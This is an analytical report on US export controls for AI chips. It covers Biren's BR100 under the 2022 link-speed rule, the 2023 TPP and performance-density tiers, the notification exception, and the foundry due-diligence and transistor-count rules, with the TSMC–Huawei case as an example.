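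Biren's claim to be below the threshold then also depended on counting neither the switched-off BLink nor the link between the two dies.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security gave little help with either. Its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), posted a week after the entry took effect, covered Hong Kong, factory buildings, US citizens working in China, existing licences and encryption, but did not explain how to count link speed. When a company asked for a technical contact to clarify the rule's new terms, Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, advised it to submit its questions as comments on the rule. One commenter later complained that the bureau had not seemed ready to advise the public on its own rule. The bureau replied that it had held a public briefing, published guidance and trained its staff. It also defended the short notice,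 saying that a long delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile.

### Whether a disabled link counts

The entry covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the higher rate, so whether it still covered the BR100 after the cut depends on how Biren disabled the link. A manufacturer can disable a link in several ways, and the legal effect depends on the method.

The easiest way to disable the link is through a setting in the firmware, the basic software that runs when the chip starts, but a customer could reverse it, so it would not have been enough. A manufacturer can also blow fuses on the die during testing. These tiny connections cannot be remade, so the chip then neither has the link nor can be programmed to have it. The manufacturer can instead leave the link's contacts unconnected inside the package. The circuit on the die would still work, but no signal could leave, and a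 customer would have to rebuild the package to use the link. If Biren had only left the link unwired on the circuit board that carries the package, the chip itself would have been unchanged and the claim would fail.

Neither SemiAnalysis nor TechNode reports which method Biren used, but the BR104 suggests that Biren could have made a real change to the BR100 without a new die. Each die has four BLinks, but Biren's tables already listed only three for the BR104 card in August 2022, before the rule. Biren therefore knew how to sell a die with one BLink unused, and a BR100 with seven could combine one die that used four with another that used three. This doesn't show whether a customer could have reversed the change.

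SemiAnalysis takes a stricter view. It notes that US officials had given no guidance on whether inactive parts of a chip count, and argues that officials could not take the risk because they could not confirm that a part was permanently off. This is understandable as policy but hard to find in the rule's text. "Programmable to have" would be an odd phrase in a rule that counted every circuit on the die, including those nobody could turn on.

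The single-die BR104 has a full PCI Express port, so the two dies in a BR100 seem to contain two, though the product offers the bandwidth of only one. A strict count would also include the unused port and raise the original BR100 from 640 to 768 GB/s, an odd result because Biren never offered that rate. It would also affect the many other chips that manufacturers sell with some circuits switched off.

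Nvidia's sales of the A800 and H800 in China support Biren's position. Del Sozzo and colleagues call the chips in these products basically identical to the unrestricted versions, and Nvidia sold them openly until the bureau rewrote the threshold in October 2023. If disabled links had counted, those sales would have needed licences, so a permanently disabled link probably did not count in practice. But Nvidia had stated publicly that no one could program the A800 to exceed the limit, and Biren is not known to have given any such assurance.

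### Whether the link between the two dies counts

The second point is more difficult for Biren because it involves far more bandwidth. The rule counted traffic "to or from integrated circuits other than volatile memories". If the integrated circuit is the whole package, traffic between the two dies doesn't count, and the revised BR100 is at 576 GB/s. If each die is an integrated circuit, each exchanges 896 GB/s with the other. Each die also has a computing score of 8,192, so it meets both conditions by itself.

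On the second reading, removing a BLink was useless. A die with four BLinks and a PCI Express port already has 384 GB/s of outside traffic, so Biren would have had to cut the die-to-die link from 896 to less than 216 GB/s. This would have damaged the chip far more than losing a BLink, because the die-to-die link lets software treat the two dies as one GPU. Chips and Cheese considers 896 GB/s fast enough for each die to use the memory attached to the other, but thinks it could be too slow when the dies share their caches, the small, fast memories on the dies themselves. It contrasts the BR100 with AMD's MI250X, which also has two dies but a slower link between them, so it works more like two GPUs with separate memories.

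The better arguments favour treating the package as a single circuit, which the control list allows. The entry added the dies together for computing power, so separating them for link speed would be inconsistent. This reading also fits Kendler's phrase "to other chips", which suggests separate products wired together in a data centre.

The exception for volatile memory does not settle whether traffic inside a package counts. If the only memory that needed the exception were HBM, which sits in the same package as the processor, the exception would mean that the drafters thought of the dies in a package as separate circuits. But many graphics cards have their memory in separate packages on the board, and those cards needed the exception on either reading.

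Later guidance from the bureau supports the opposite reading. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) define a chiplet, a die designed for use with others in one package, as "a tiny integrated circuit". Each half of a BR100 fits that definition, and if it applied to the 2022 entry, traffic over the link between the halves would count. But the bureau wrote the definition fourteen months after the entry, to explain how to measure die area under a different formula, and probably wasn't thinking of link speed.

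The question also affected what TSMC could ship before packaging. TSMC often sends whole wafers, the discs of silicon from which dies are cut, to other companies that cut and package them. The Bureau of Industry and Security had included a note requiring exporters to judge a wafer by the same parameters as a finished chip, once its function was determined, although SemiAnalysis complained that the US documents gave no guidance on wafers. Under that note, every die on a wafer of Biren's dies is above the threshold if the link between dies counts, and below it, with at most 384 GB/s, if the link does not count.

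This second possibility would have left a large gap in the controls. A Chinese company could have imported wafers of dies that were each below the threshold and joined them in pairs to make BR100s with all eight BLinks. SemiAnalysis says several Chinese firms could already do this kind of packaging with tools the United States did not restrict. The bureau's October 2022 guidance confirmed that its new limits on supplying Chinese chip factories did not cover packaging plants that left the chip's technology level unchanged. TSMC did part of Biren's packaging itself, so this route would have required TSMC to change how it delivered the order.

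SemiAnalysis makes a similar argument against the BR104. The BR104's die still contains the die-to-die link, which is inactive without a second die, so a packaging firm could in theory take BR104s apart and rebuild them as BR100s. This is conjecture, and SemiAnalysis offers no example of anyone doing it. Detaching large dies from their packages without damage, in the numbers a data centre needs, would be slow and wasteful. The possibility is a reason to watch where BR104s go, but it hardly shows that the BR104 itself was above the threshold.

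### Who could have checked

The October rule treated a chip's link speed as the highest value its manufacturer claimed "in a manual or brochure", so exporters could look up the figure instead of measuring it. The rule also meant that Biren changed the main evidence about its own chip when it edited its website.

Biren's edit to its website did not establish whether the chip itself had changed. Biren's August slides, which showed eight BLinks, were still public. If the revised BR100 was physically the same part, 640 GB/s was still both its highest claimed rate and its actual rate, whatever the website said. If Biren had permanently disabled a link, the slides described a different product. Someone would have had to examine the chip to find out which was true, because the documents were not enough to tell.

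TSMC was in the best position to do so. It had the die layout, which showed all four BLinks, and it handled part of the packaging. But the layout shows only what a die contains when it leaves the factory. Someone could blow a fuse or load different firmware later, possibly at another company, so TSMC would have had to carry out that step itself or rely on Biren's word.

SemiAnalysis and Peddie both overstate somewhat when they write that the US government would have had no way to validate that the eighth link was off. An engineer with a finished BR100 could try to start the link, and success would prove that the chip was above the threshold. A failed attempt would be much weaker evidence, since Biren might have firmware that the engineer lacked. A convincing check would have needed Biren's design documents and samples from later deliveries, and American officials had no obvious means of getting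 either from a company in Shanghai.

Companies can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security to classify a product, and an official answer on the BR100 would have protected TSMC. Bloomberg did not report that Biren or TSMC had asked for one. According to Peddie, Biren in practice had to prove that its chips were below the limits or obtain a licence before TSMC would continue, although the 2022 entry did not place that burden on the designer.

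### A changed specification or a changed chip

There is good evidence that Biren changed the BR100's specification. SemiAnalysis compared the old and new versions, the Financial Times also reported the 640 and 576 GB/s figures, and subtracting one BLink from the published total of 640 GB/s leaves exactly 576 GB/s.

It is much less certain whether Biren changed the chip. The new specification appeared within weeks of the rule, which is too soon for a new die, since T-Head expected its own alteration to take months. At that point Biren could at most have disabled a link in dies that TSMC had already made. It may equally have changed only the description, hoping to satisfy TSMC first and modify the product later. The Financial Times' source said a redesign had only started, which is compatible with both possibilities. No independent measurement of a seven-link BR100 has come to light.

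It is also unclear whether TSMC ever resumed production. The Standard's *China AI chip firm Biren to launch Hong Kong IPO* attributes Biren's loss of access to TSMC to its Entity Listing in 2023. If that is accurate, the suspension of October 2022 must have ended before the listing. But the remark is a single sentence of background in a story about a share sale, and it may simply omit the earlier suspension. Tom's Hardware's *Biren kicks off Hong Kong IPO* reports only that the listing limited Biren's access to certain foreign technologies and suppliers.

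Biren's own filings deal more with its later business. The prospectus for its Hong Kong share sale, dated 22 December 2025, listed US trade restrictions among the risks to its finances, according to Tom's Hardware. In Biren Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the chairman names the BR106 and BR166, but not the BR100, as products that reached volume production and sale in 2025. The omission could mean that the seven-link version never became a significant product, but it is poor evidence of what TSMC made in the year after the suspension, because by 2025 Biren had been on the Entity List for two years and could not have ordered the chip from TSMC at any link speed.

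## The October 2023 threshold: total performance and performance density

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote entry 3A090 and removed link speed as a criterion, so the number of working BLinks on a BR100 no longer had any legal effect. From 17 November 2023, whether a chip needed a licence depended on its computing power and the area of silicon that produced it. Designers could now use links of any speed, but they could no longer keep a powerful chip outside the rule by slowing its links.

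BIS's announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), attributes the change to public comments, recent technology and a review of the first rule's effect on national security. According to CSET, BIS was reacting to chips such as those Nvidia had designed for China, which BIS considered nearly as good for training AI models as the restricted ones. The link-speed measure remains only in 3A991.p, the lower category with the 150 GB/s limit, which may be why BIS told a commenter that it was keeping the measure.

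### Total processing performance

The new measure of computing power is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate computations the chip can do per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), the step neural networks repeat most. Manufacturers count it as two operations, so the 2 in the formula converts MacTOPS into the TOPS on a data sheet. The A100 does 156 trillion of these computations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, the same as under the old formula.

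BIS removed most of the ambiguity about what an operation is by counting only this computation. Comparing or shifting binary digits no longer adds to the score. BIS also dropped the separate formula for units that do not work from instructions. The branch for analogue units is gone too, because the new entry covers only circuits with at least one digital processing unit.

The bit length is now that of the longer input to the multiplication, regardless of the length of the sum. The chip that could score either 3,200 or 6,400 under the 2022 text, because of its 32-bit sums, now scores 3,200. Shortening only one input does not lower the score, because if a chip multiplies 4-bit model weights by 16-bit data, every operation counts as a 16-bit one.

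The exporter had to calculate TPP from dense performance figures, using the bit length that gave the highest result and the manufacturer's highest published claim, so a designer could still lower a chip's TPP by lowering its clock speed.

BIS has since used TPP for other purposes. The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows case-by-case review of some exports from the United States of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The November 2026 rule applies TPP to whole data centres. Morrison Foerster put that rule's limit on remote computing for Chinese companies at a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or about 760 H100s.

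### Performance density

The second measure divides TPP by an area of silicon:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres.

The applicable area is the whole area of every logic die made with "non-planar" transistors. In these transistors, the channel that carries the current stands up from the silicon surface and the gate that switches the current wraps around it, whereas the channel in older, planar transistors lies flat. Foundries generally use non-planar transistors at 16 nm and below, so TSMC's 7 nm dies count in full.

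According to CSET, Kendler clarified at a November 2023 briefing that the applicable area includes the caches on a logic die but excludes separate memory stacks such as HBM. A designer can therefore lower a chip's performance density by enlarging the cache, but not by adding HBM. A chip made entirely with planar transistors has an applicable area of zero, and the technical notes do not explain what its density would be.

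CSET describes density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, because newer manufacturing processes and better designs fit more computing into the same area. Density rose across three generations of Nvidia data-centre chips with dies of about the same size. The V100 of 2017 has a TPP of 2,000 on 815 square millimetres, a density of 2.5. The A100 of 2020 reaches 6.0 and the H100 of 2022 about 19.

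For a package with several dies, the exporter adds up the TPP of all the processing units and divides by the combined area of the logic dies. If each of n identical dies has a TPP of t and an area of a, then

TPP = n × t, and density = (n × t) ÷ (n × a) = t ÷ a.

Joining two identical dies doubles the TPP and leaves the density unchanged. The link between them is not part of the calculation, so whether each half of a BR100 was a separate circuit no longer mattered much.

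### The two tiers

BIS used the two measures to define tier 3A090.a and a new, less strict tier, 3A090.b. A chip belongs to a tier if it fits either of that tier's rows in the table.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2400 to under 4800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

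In practice the last row ends at a TPP of 4800, because any chip at or above that figure is already in 3A090.a.

The first row keeps the 2022 computing threshold. The other rows address a problem that this threshold would have left even without the link-speed condition. A buyer could get around the threshold by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips", as BIS put it, and combining them. BIS was also concerned about less powerful chips that "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large models.

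Lowering the TPP threshold to 1600 for every chip would have addressed some of these, but CSET argues that it would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips, which the government did not want to control. Performance density separates the older chips from the newer ones. The V100, for example, has a TPP above 1600, but its density is too low for either tier.

BIS did not explain why it chose 5.92. The A100's performance density is only 2 percent above that threshold, and its computing power was also slightly above the 2022 threshold.

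The next table applies the test to the chips discussed so far. Biren's figures are those it published in 2022, and the A800 has the same die as the A100.

| Chip | TPP | Logic die area | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BR100 | 16,384 | 1,074 mm² | 15.3 | 3A090.a |
| BR104 | 8,192 | 537 mm² | 15.3 | 3A090.a |
| A800 | 4,992 | 826 mm² | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4090 | about 5,300 | 609 mm² | 8.7 | 3A090.a, with a notification exception |
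| V100 | 2,000 | 815 mm² | 2.5 | Not controlled |

The BR100, BR104 and A800 are all in the stricter tier, 3A090.a, on TPP alone, whatever their link speed. A small reduction in the A800's clock speed, to 1.35 gigahertz, would move it to 3A090.b, because its TPP would fall to just under 4,800 and its density to 5.8, below the 5.92 limit. The BR104 would need a much larger change. Its density is more than twice the limit, so it would stay in 3A090.a until its TPP fell below about 3,180.

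### Chips for gaming and chips for data centres

BIS exempted chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters", provided their TPP is below 4800, regardless of their performance density. BIS said it did not want the new limits to cover more and more consumer chips as technology improved, and it asked for comments on how to define the exempted group more precisely.

A designer has to satisfy both parts of the phrase. CSET expects officials and lawyers to look for features that suit a data centre, such as a socket for fast connections, and to read press releases and data sheets. Calling an accelerator a gaming card would therefore not be enough if its hardware suited a data centre. But the test concerns what the designer intended and advertised, so a customer who installs a thousand gaming cards in a data centre does not change their classification.

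The exemption allowed a Chinese designer to order a desktop graphics chip with a TPP of 4,700 from TSMC without a licence under 3A090, about twice the TPP it could obtain in a single-die data-centre chip. Moore Threads, which sells graphics cards, was the obvious candidate, but BIS added the company to the Entity List on the day it announced the rule. The exemption was of no use to Enflame or T-Head, whose AI chips are meant for data centres.

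### Notification instead of a licence

BIS also created the Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) exception, which lets a supplier ship some controlled chips to China after giving notice. It covers data-centre chips in 3A090.b and gaming or other non-data-centre chips in 3A090.a. The RTX 4090 has a TPP above 4800 but qualifies because it is a gaming card.

The text of the exception, BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, sets out the procedure:

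1. The supplier notifies BIS at least 25 calendar days before the first shipment, giving the chip's TPP and density and a document that shows how the designer built and marketed it.
2. BIS reviews the notification with other government departments.
3. By the twenty-fifth day, BIS either confirms that the supplier can use the exception or requires a licence application.

The supplier also needs a written purchase order before shipping. One notification can cover repeated shipments of the same chip to the same customer, up to the quantity and value stated in it.

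CSET calls this an "expedited license," which is fair because a supplier has to wait for an answer and BIS can refuse. CSET also notes that the standard for reviewing notifications is unknown. No figures have come to light on how many notifications BIS has accepted.

In April 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) divided the exception in two. NAC now applies to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and a second exception, which requires no notice, applies to most other restricted countries. BIS also extended the notice requirement to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. These subsidiaries had been a concern from the start, and BIS (2026) repeated in May that advanced chips for a company headquartered in China need a licence even if its office or data centre is elsewhere.

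### Whether the exception could help a Chinese design

Suppose a company in Shanghai designs a data-centre chip with a TPP of 3,000 on a 700-square-millimetre die. Its performance density is 4.3, so it falls under 3A090.b. The exception covers reexports, including shipments from Taiwan to China, so TSMC could in principle notify BIS and send the finished chips after 25 days.

The designer would need a licence to send TSMC the design file for a chip in either tier, even if TSMC could ship the chip itself on notice. Design files fall under a separate entry in the control list, 3E001. The NAC exception covers chips, computers and some software but does not mention 3E001, and the exceptions listed under 3E001 leave out 3A090 technology. Only a designer who had avoided American design software could escape this requirement, and few designers of advanced chips could do without that software in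 2023.

The supplier also cannot use NAC for the finished chip if the Entity List requires a licence, which rules out Biren and Moore Threads. Since January 2025, according to Morrison Foerster, foundries have had to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres, a combination that NAC excludes.

In practice, a Chinese company that wanted to order from TSMC without a licence therefore had to keep its chip below the bottom of 3A090.b. The lower tier was milder for Nvidia than for a designer in Shanghai, because Nvidia could send its own design files to TSMC without this restriction.

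### How much computing power remained available

A data-centre chip is outside both tiers in the following cases.

- **TPP below 1600.** The chip is uncontrolled at any density.
- **TPP from 1600 to under 2400.** The density must be below 3.2, so the logic dies must cover more than TPP ÷ 3.2 square millimetres. That is 500 at the bottom of the range and 750 at the top.
- **TPP from 2400 to under 4800.** The density must be below 1.6, so the area must be more than TPP ÷ 1.6. That is 1,500 square millimetres at the bottom and 3,000 at the top.

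At a TPP of 2,400, the required area doubles from 750 to 1,500 square millimetres. No single die can be that large, because current lithography machines print an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. At a density below 1.6, a die of that size would have a TPP of less than 1,373. The best uncontrolled data-centre chip on one die therefore has a TPP just under 2,400. Divided by 16, that is just under 150 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, slightly less than half the A100's 312 trillion.

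The next table reverses the calculation and gives the TPP that a chip must stay below for a given area of logic silicon.

| Logic die area | TPP limit | Dense 16-bit operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 mm² | 1,600 | 100 trillion |
| 600 mm² | 1,920 | 120 trillion |
| 750 to 1,500 mm² | 2,400 | 150 trillion |
| 1,716 mm² (two dies of maximum size) | 2,746 | 172 trillion |
| 2,574 mm² (three) | 4,118 | 257 trillion |
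| 3,000 mm² or more | 4,800 | 300 trillion |

Adding a second die of maximum size doubles the silicon but raises the total performance limit by only 14 percent. To come close to an A100's performance, a designer would need four dies and more than 3.6 times the A100's area. Most designers would do better to use one die and accept the total performance limit of 2400. Companies such as MetaX, which reportedly prepared a downgraded chip called the C280 for TSMC to manufacture, faced these limits.

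Even a single-die chip at the limit uses silicon wastefully. At the BR104's density, a TPP of 2400 would take 157 square millimetres, but the rule requires at least 750. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for roughly 400 dies of the smaller size but only 70 of the larger, and a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. The rule gives designers a reason to fill the extra area with cache, which counts towards the area, adds nothing to TPP and can make an AI chip faster in use. Designers can also use an older process, such as 12 or 16 nm, where transistors take up more room and the density is therefore lower, but the chip then uses more energy for the same work.

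A designer can also permanently switch off most of the arithmetic units on a large die, which lowers the TPP and, because the area stays the same, the density. Under the 2022 rule, giving up one of eight BLinks had seemed to be enough for Biren to avoid the controls. Under the October 2023 thresholds, Biren would have had to switch off 28 of the BR100's 32 clusters of arithmetic units and sell a chip with one-eighth of its original computing power. With five clusters active, the chip would have a TPP of 2,560 and a density of 2.4, still inside 3A090.b.

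A BR104 with four active clusters on its single die would have a TPP of 2,048 and a performance density of 3.8, so 3A090.b would cover it. A BR100 with four active clusters would have the same TPP, but its second die adds 537 square millimetres of silicon, which would lower the density to 1.9 and leave the chip uncontrolled. These choices were hypothetical for Biren, because its Entity Listing that October applied whatever the chip's performance.

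### Buying more chips

The density measure restricts but does not rule out combining many smaller chips, although BIS said that it "prevents" a buyer from doing so. Three chips with a TPP just under 2400 have more total computing power than an A100, and seven have more than an H100. Density does not matter below a TPP of 1600, so a designer can use the best available process to make a small, efficient chip. Four chips just under that limit also exceed an A100.

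The rule made it more expensive to match a powerful chip by combining weaker ones. If BIS had dropped the link-speed criterion and kept only the 4800 threshold, a buyer could have matched an H100 with four chips. The lower limits raise that number to seven, or to ten for chips just under 1600. Each chip needs its own package, memory, power supply and place on a circuit board, and the chips must go on separate boards if their combined performance on one board would exceed the threshold.

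But removing the link-speed condition loosened one constraint. After October 2023, designers could make the links between chips as fast as they liked, which matters more as a customer uses more chips for one job. They could also add as much memory bandwidth as they could buy. Nvidia combined fast links and high memory bandwidth with a low TPP in its next chip for China, the H20. A Chinese designer could do the same at TSMC for as long as it could get HBM.

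The fixed limit also became stricter over time relative to the best chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit computing power of Nvidia's chips had doubled about every 1.4 years. They calculate that the gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips was 23.6-fold before the United States relaxed its policy on the H200 and 3.54-fold after. The relaxation does not extend to Chinese chips made in Taiwan.

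## How a foundry establishes whether a chip is below the threshold

TSMC has to decide whether a chip needs a licence before there is a finished chip to test. The threshold applies to the performance of the finished product, but at this stage TSMC has the circuit layout and the customer's statement of what the chip will do. Since 2022, BIS has tried several ways to address this problem, each relying less on the customer's word.

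### What a layout shows

A foundry can read a die's area from the layout, but the other input to performance density, TPP, is much harder to determine. The foundry would have to pick out the multipliers among tens of billions of transistors, work out which number formats they handle, and find out how fast the designer intends to run them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) acknowledged that performance can be hard to judge from a design file, and that contracts may forbid the foundry from analysing the file. Designers have reason to insist on such terms because the foundry also works for their competitors.

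The layout alone cannot establish whether a chip is below the threshold, because the chip's TPP also depends on later decisions. Biren's die has 16 clusters of arithmetic units, and each adds 512 to the TPP at a clock speed of 1 gigahertz. A chip with one such die and three working clusters has a TPP of 1,536 and needs no licence under 3A090. With all 16 clusters working, its TPP is 8,192, and a second such die in the package raises it to 16,384. TSMC would print the same die from the same layout in all three cases. The differences arise during testing and packaging, both of which another company may do.

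### The customer's word

The October 2022 rule included a model certificate that a supplier could sign to tell the next company in the supply chain that an item fell under the foreign direct product rule. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that companies could use the form for all its foreign direct product rules. A signed statement creates a record and makes someone answerable if it is false, but the foundry learns only what the customer chooses to disclose about the chip. Nor does the statement fully protect the foundry, which cannot simply accept it if there is reason to doubt it.

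TSMC looked at some designs itself, as it reportedly did with Biren's before suspending their production in October 2022. One commenter warned BIS that firms unsure of the rule would "over-comply" and refuse exports that the rule allowed.

### Fifty billion transistors and HBM

In October 2023, BIS added five "red flags", circumstances that oblige a supplier to investigate before it ships. Red Flag 19 mattered most to foundries. It covered any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, which BIS considered highly likely to need a licence, whatever performance the customer stated. If the foundry could not resolve its doubts, it was supposed to ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence.

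The A100 has HBM and 54 billion transistors, so it was again just above the line, which was 50 billion. But BIS conceded in January 2025 that many chips that need a licence have fewer transistors than the A100. A foundry could not use the red flag to check what a customer had said about a chip with fewer than 50 billion. BIS also described how a customer could exploit the transistor limit by ordering a die just below it and having a packaging company build the die into a product above the performance threshold.

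### How TSMC dies reached Huawei

In autumn 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator, and found a die made by TSMC. Huawei was on the Entity List, so TSMC needed a licence to make such a die for it. TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, according to a Reuters story carried by BusinessWorld, *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*. The same story in the South China Morning Post cites people familiar with the US investigation, who said that a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei obtained millions of dies through Sophgo in 2023 and 2024.

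TSMC had the layout and still made the dies, so access to the design was not a sufficient safeguard. Public accounts do not establish what Sophgo told TSMC about the chip's performance or who would receive it. A false statement about either could have been enough to get the dies made. Red Flag 19 was in force for much of the period and, as far as is known, did not stop the orders.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department had ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain AI chips made at 7 nm and below to Chinese customers. The order came in a letter, like those Washington had sent Nvidia and AMD two years earlier. A source later told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process in November 2026. If so, the order did not permanently end all such work, possibly because the rule of January 2025 reopened a narrower route.

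TSMC came under investigation, and in April 2025 two people told Reuters that it could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* explains that the rules allow a penalty of up to twice the value of the unauthorised transactions, so a $1 billion fine would imply at least $500 million worth of chips. The Commerce Department had not yet taken official action, which usually begins with a letter that lists the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond.

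No penalty or settlement involving TSMC has become public since. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) describes the American chip-equipment maker's February 2026 payment as the second-highest penalty in BIS's history. The highest must be the $300 million that the disk-drive maker Seagate paid in 2023, so TSMC cannot have paid $1 billion by February 2026.

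### The presumption of January 2025

BIS published its foundry due diligence rule on 16 January 2025 and required compliance from the end of that month. Foundries must now presume that every logic chip made at 16 or 14 nm and below falls under 3A090.a, rather than look for suspicious chips among ordinary ones. They need a licence unless they can overcome the presumption. Biren had faced this burden informally in 2022, when it had to convince TSMC that its chip was exempt.

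The rule offered a foundry three ways to overcome the presumption:

- **By designer.** BIS has approved the designer, or the designer meets criteria for a temporary "authorised" status.
- **By the foundry's own packaging.** The foundry packages the chip outside Macau, China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the transistor count is below a limit.
- **By an approved packaging company.** A company on BIS's list packages the chip and attests to the count.

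According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the basic limit on the transistor count is 30 billion for the whole package, and it rises over time for chips without HBM.

| Year of shipment | With HBM | Without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The wording gives no separate 2028 limit for chips without HBM. Taken literally, it would return the limit to 30 billion for that year, which BIS can hardly have intended.

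Chinese designers could not use the designer route. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, which a former TSMC lawyer co-wrote, explains that an eligible designer had to be located in Taiwan or a close US ally and could not be headquartered in China. No Chinese packaging company was approved either, so CSIS advised Chinese designers to move their packaging to approved companies elsewhere. CSIS says TSMC reportedly stopped shipping orders packaged at Chinese sites, even sites run by approved companies.

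CSIS also points out that the rule reached further than the industry had expected. A foundry might have to refuse a 16 nm chip with no AI function and with computing power far below the threshold because nobody acceptable to BIS could vouch for it. Foundries also had to complete a vetting form for their design customers and report to BIS.

### Why BIS counts transistors

BIS wanted a measure that the foundry could check itself. It described the manufacturing process, or node, as "immediately verifiable by the foundry", since the foundry runs it. The foundry can estimate the transistor count of each die, either with software that reads the layout or by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process fits into a square millimetre. For a package with several dies, the foundry has to learn from the packaging company what else the package contains.

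The transistor count does not depend on the clock speed, the number format or how many arithmetic units the manufacturer leaves switched on. Revising the published specifications or loading different firmware does not change it either. Only packaging can change the count, so the limit applies to the package, and the company that does the packaging has to attest to the count.

The transistor count limit must exclude memory, because otherwise no chip with HBM could pass. Each of the BR100's four HBM stacks holds 16 gigabytes, and storing each bit takes a transistor, so one stack has more than 100 billion transistors. HBM does, however, affect which limit applies.

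For a given process, a limit on transistor count is in effect a limit on silicon area. The BR100 has 77 billion transistors on 1,074 square millimetres, or about 72 million per square millimetre. At that density, a 7 nm chip reaches the 30 billion limit at about 420 square millimetres, roughly half the largest die a lithography machine can print. The V100, made on a 12 nm process, has only 26 million per square millimetre, so a die of the maximum size would have about 22 billion. A single-die chip made at 12 or 16 nm was therefore almost certain to be below the limit. Its designer needed acceptable packaging and an attestation, but did not have to change the chip.

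### What the count gets wrong

Transistor count can overestimate a chip's TPP because only some transistors multiply numbers. Apple's M1 Max, a laptop processor from 2021, has 57 billion transistors and a TPP far below 1600. Apple is an approved designer, so the overestimate does not affect it, but a Chinese company with a similar laptop processor would have needed a licence.

The ratio of computing power to transistors also varies widely among AI chips. The last column of this table shows the TPP each chip would have at 30 billion transistors if its proportions stayed the same.

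| Chip | Transistors | TPP | TPP at 30 billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BR100 | 77 billion | 16,384 | about 6,400 |
| H100 | 80 billion | about 15,800 | about 5,900 |
| V100 | 21 billion | 2,000 | about 2,800 |
| A100 | 54 billion | 4,992 | about 2,800 |
| H20 | 80 billion | about 2,400 | about 900 |

Nvidia made the H20 for China by disabling most of the H100's computing power. The disabled transistors remain on the chip, so the H20 has as many transistors as the H100 but about a seventh of its total processing performance (TPP).

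A chip can stay under the limit of 30 billion transistors and still have a high TPP if its designer devotes most of it to arithmetic. BIS would have had to set the limit below 8 billion to exclude every chip with the BR100's proportions and a TPP of 1600 or more. Phone processors have more transistors than that, so a limit that low would have stopped much of the trade in consumer electronics.

### The BR100's 77 billion transistors

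Biren's chips illustrate both kinds of error. Biren has been on the Entity List since October 2023, so the discussion below is about a hypothetical unlisted company with the same designs.

Under Red Flag 19, a foundry clearly has to investigate the complete BR100, which has 77 billion transistors and HBM. But each of its two dies has about 38.5 billion, so a foundry that delivers the dies to another company for packaging handles nothing above 50 billion. The single-die BR104 is also below 50 billion, even with its HBM in place, although its TPP of 8,192 is 1.7 times the threshold. BIS remarked that chips below 50 billion transistors could need a licence, and the BR104, which Biren had advertised in 2022, was an example.

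Both Biren products exceed the limit of 30 billion transistors, with 77 billion and 38.5 billion, but a somewhat smaller design could have fallen below it. A die with 12 of Biren's clusters instead of 16, shrunk in proportion, would have about 29 billion transistors and a TPP of 6,144, which is 28 percent above the threshold. The attestation would overcome the presumption but would not change the chip's classification. A foundry that knew the real TPP would therefore still need a licence, though it could not have learned this from the transistor count.

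Counting transistors can also make an unrestricted chip appear restricted. A BR100 with only four clusters switched on would be outside both tiers of the October 2023 rule, but it would still have 77 billion transistors, most of them idle, so the foundry would have to presume that it was restricted.

This affects more than one chip, because the two rules reward opposite designs. For a given TPP, a larger die lowers the performance density but holds more transistors. A single-die chip with a TPP just under 2400 needs 750 square millimetres, which would hold about 54 billion transistors at the BR100's transistor density. A designer who wanted to use 7 nm and stay below 30 billion transistors had to keep the die to about 420 square millimetres, where the TPP limit is 1600.

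The January 2025 rule lowered the usable limit for 7 nm chips from Chinese designers by a third, without changing any number in 3A090. At 12 nm, 750 square millimetres holds only about 19 billion transistors, so designers willing to use that older process could still work to the higher limit.

### Testing the finished chip

BIS requires a measurement in one case. Under the January 2026 Federal Register rule on the H200 and similar chips, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chip's performance. The test measures the performance that the threshold limits, including the combined effect of clock speed, disabled units and packaging.

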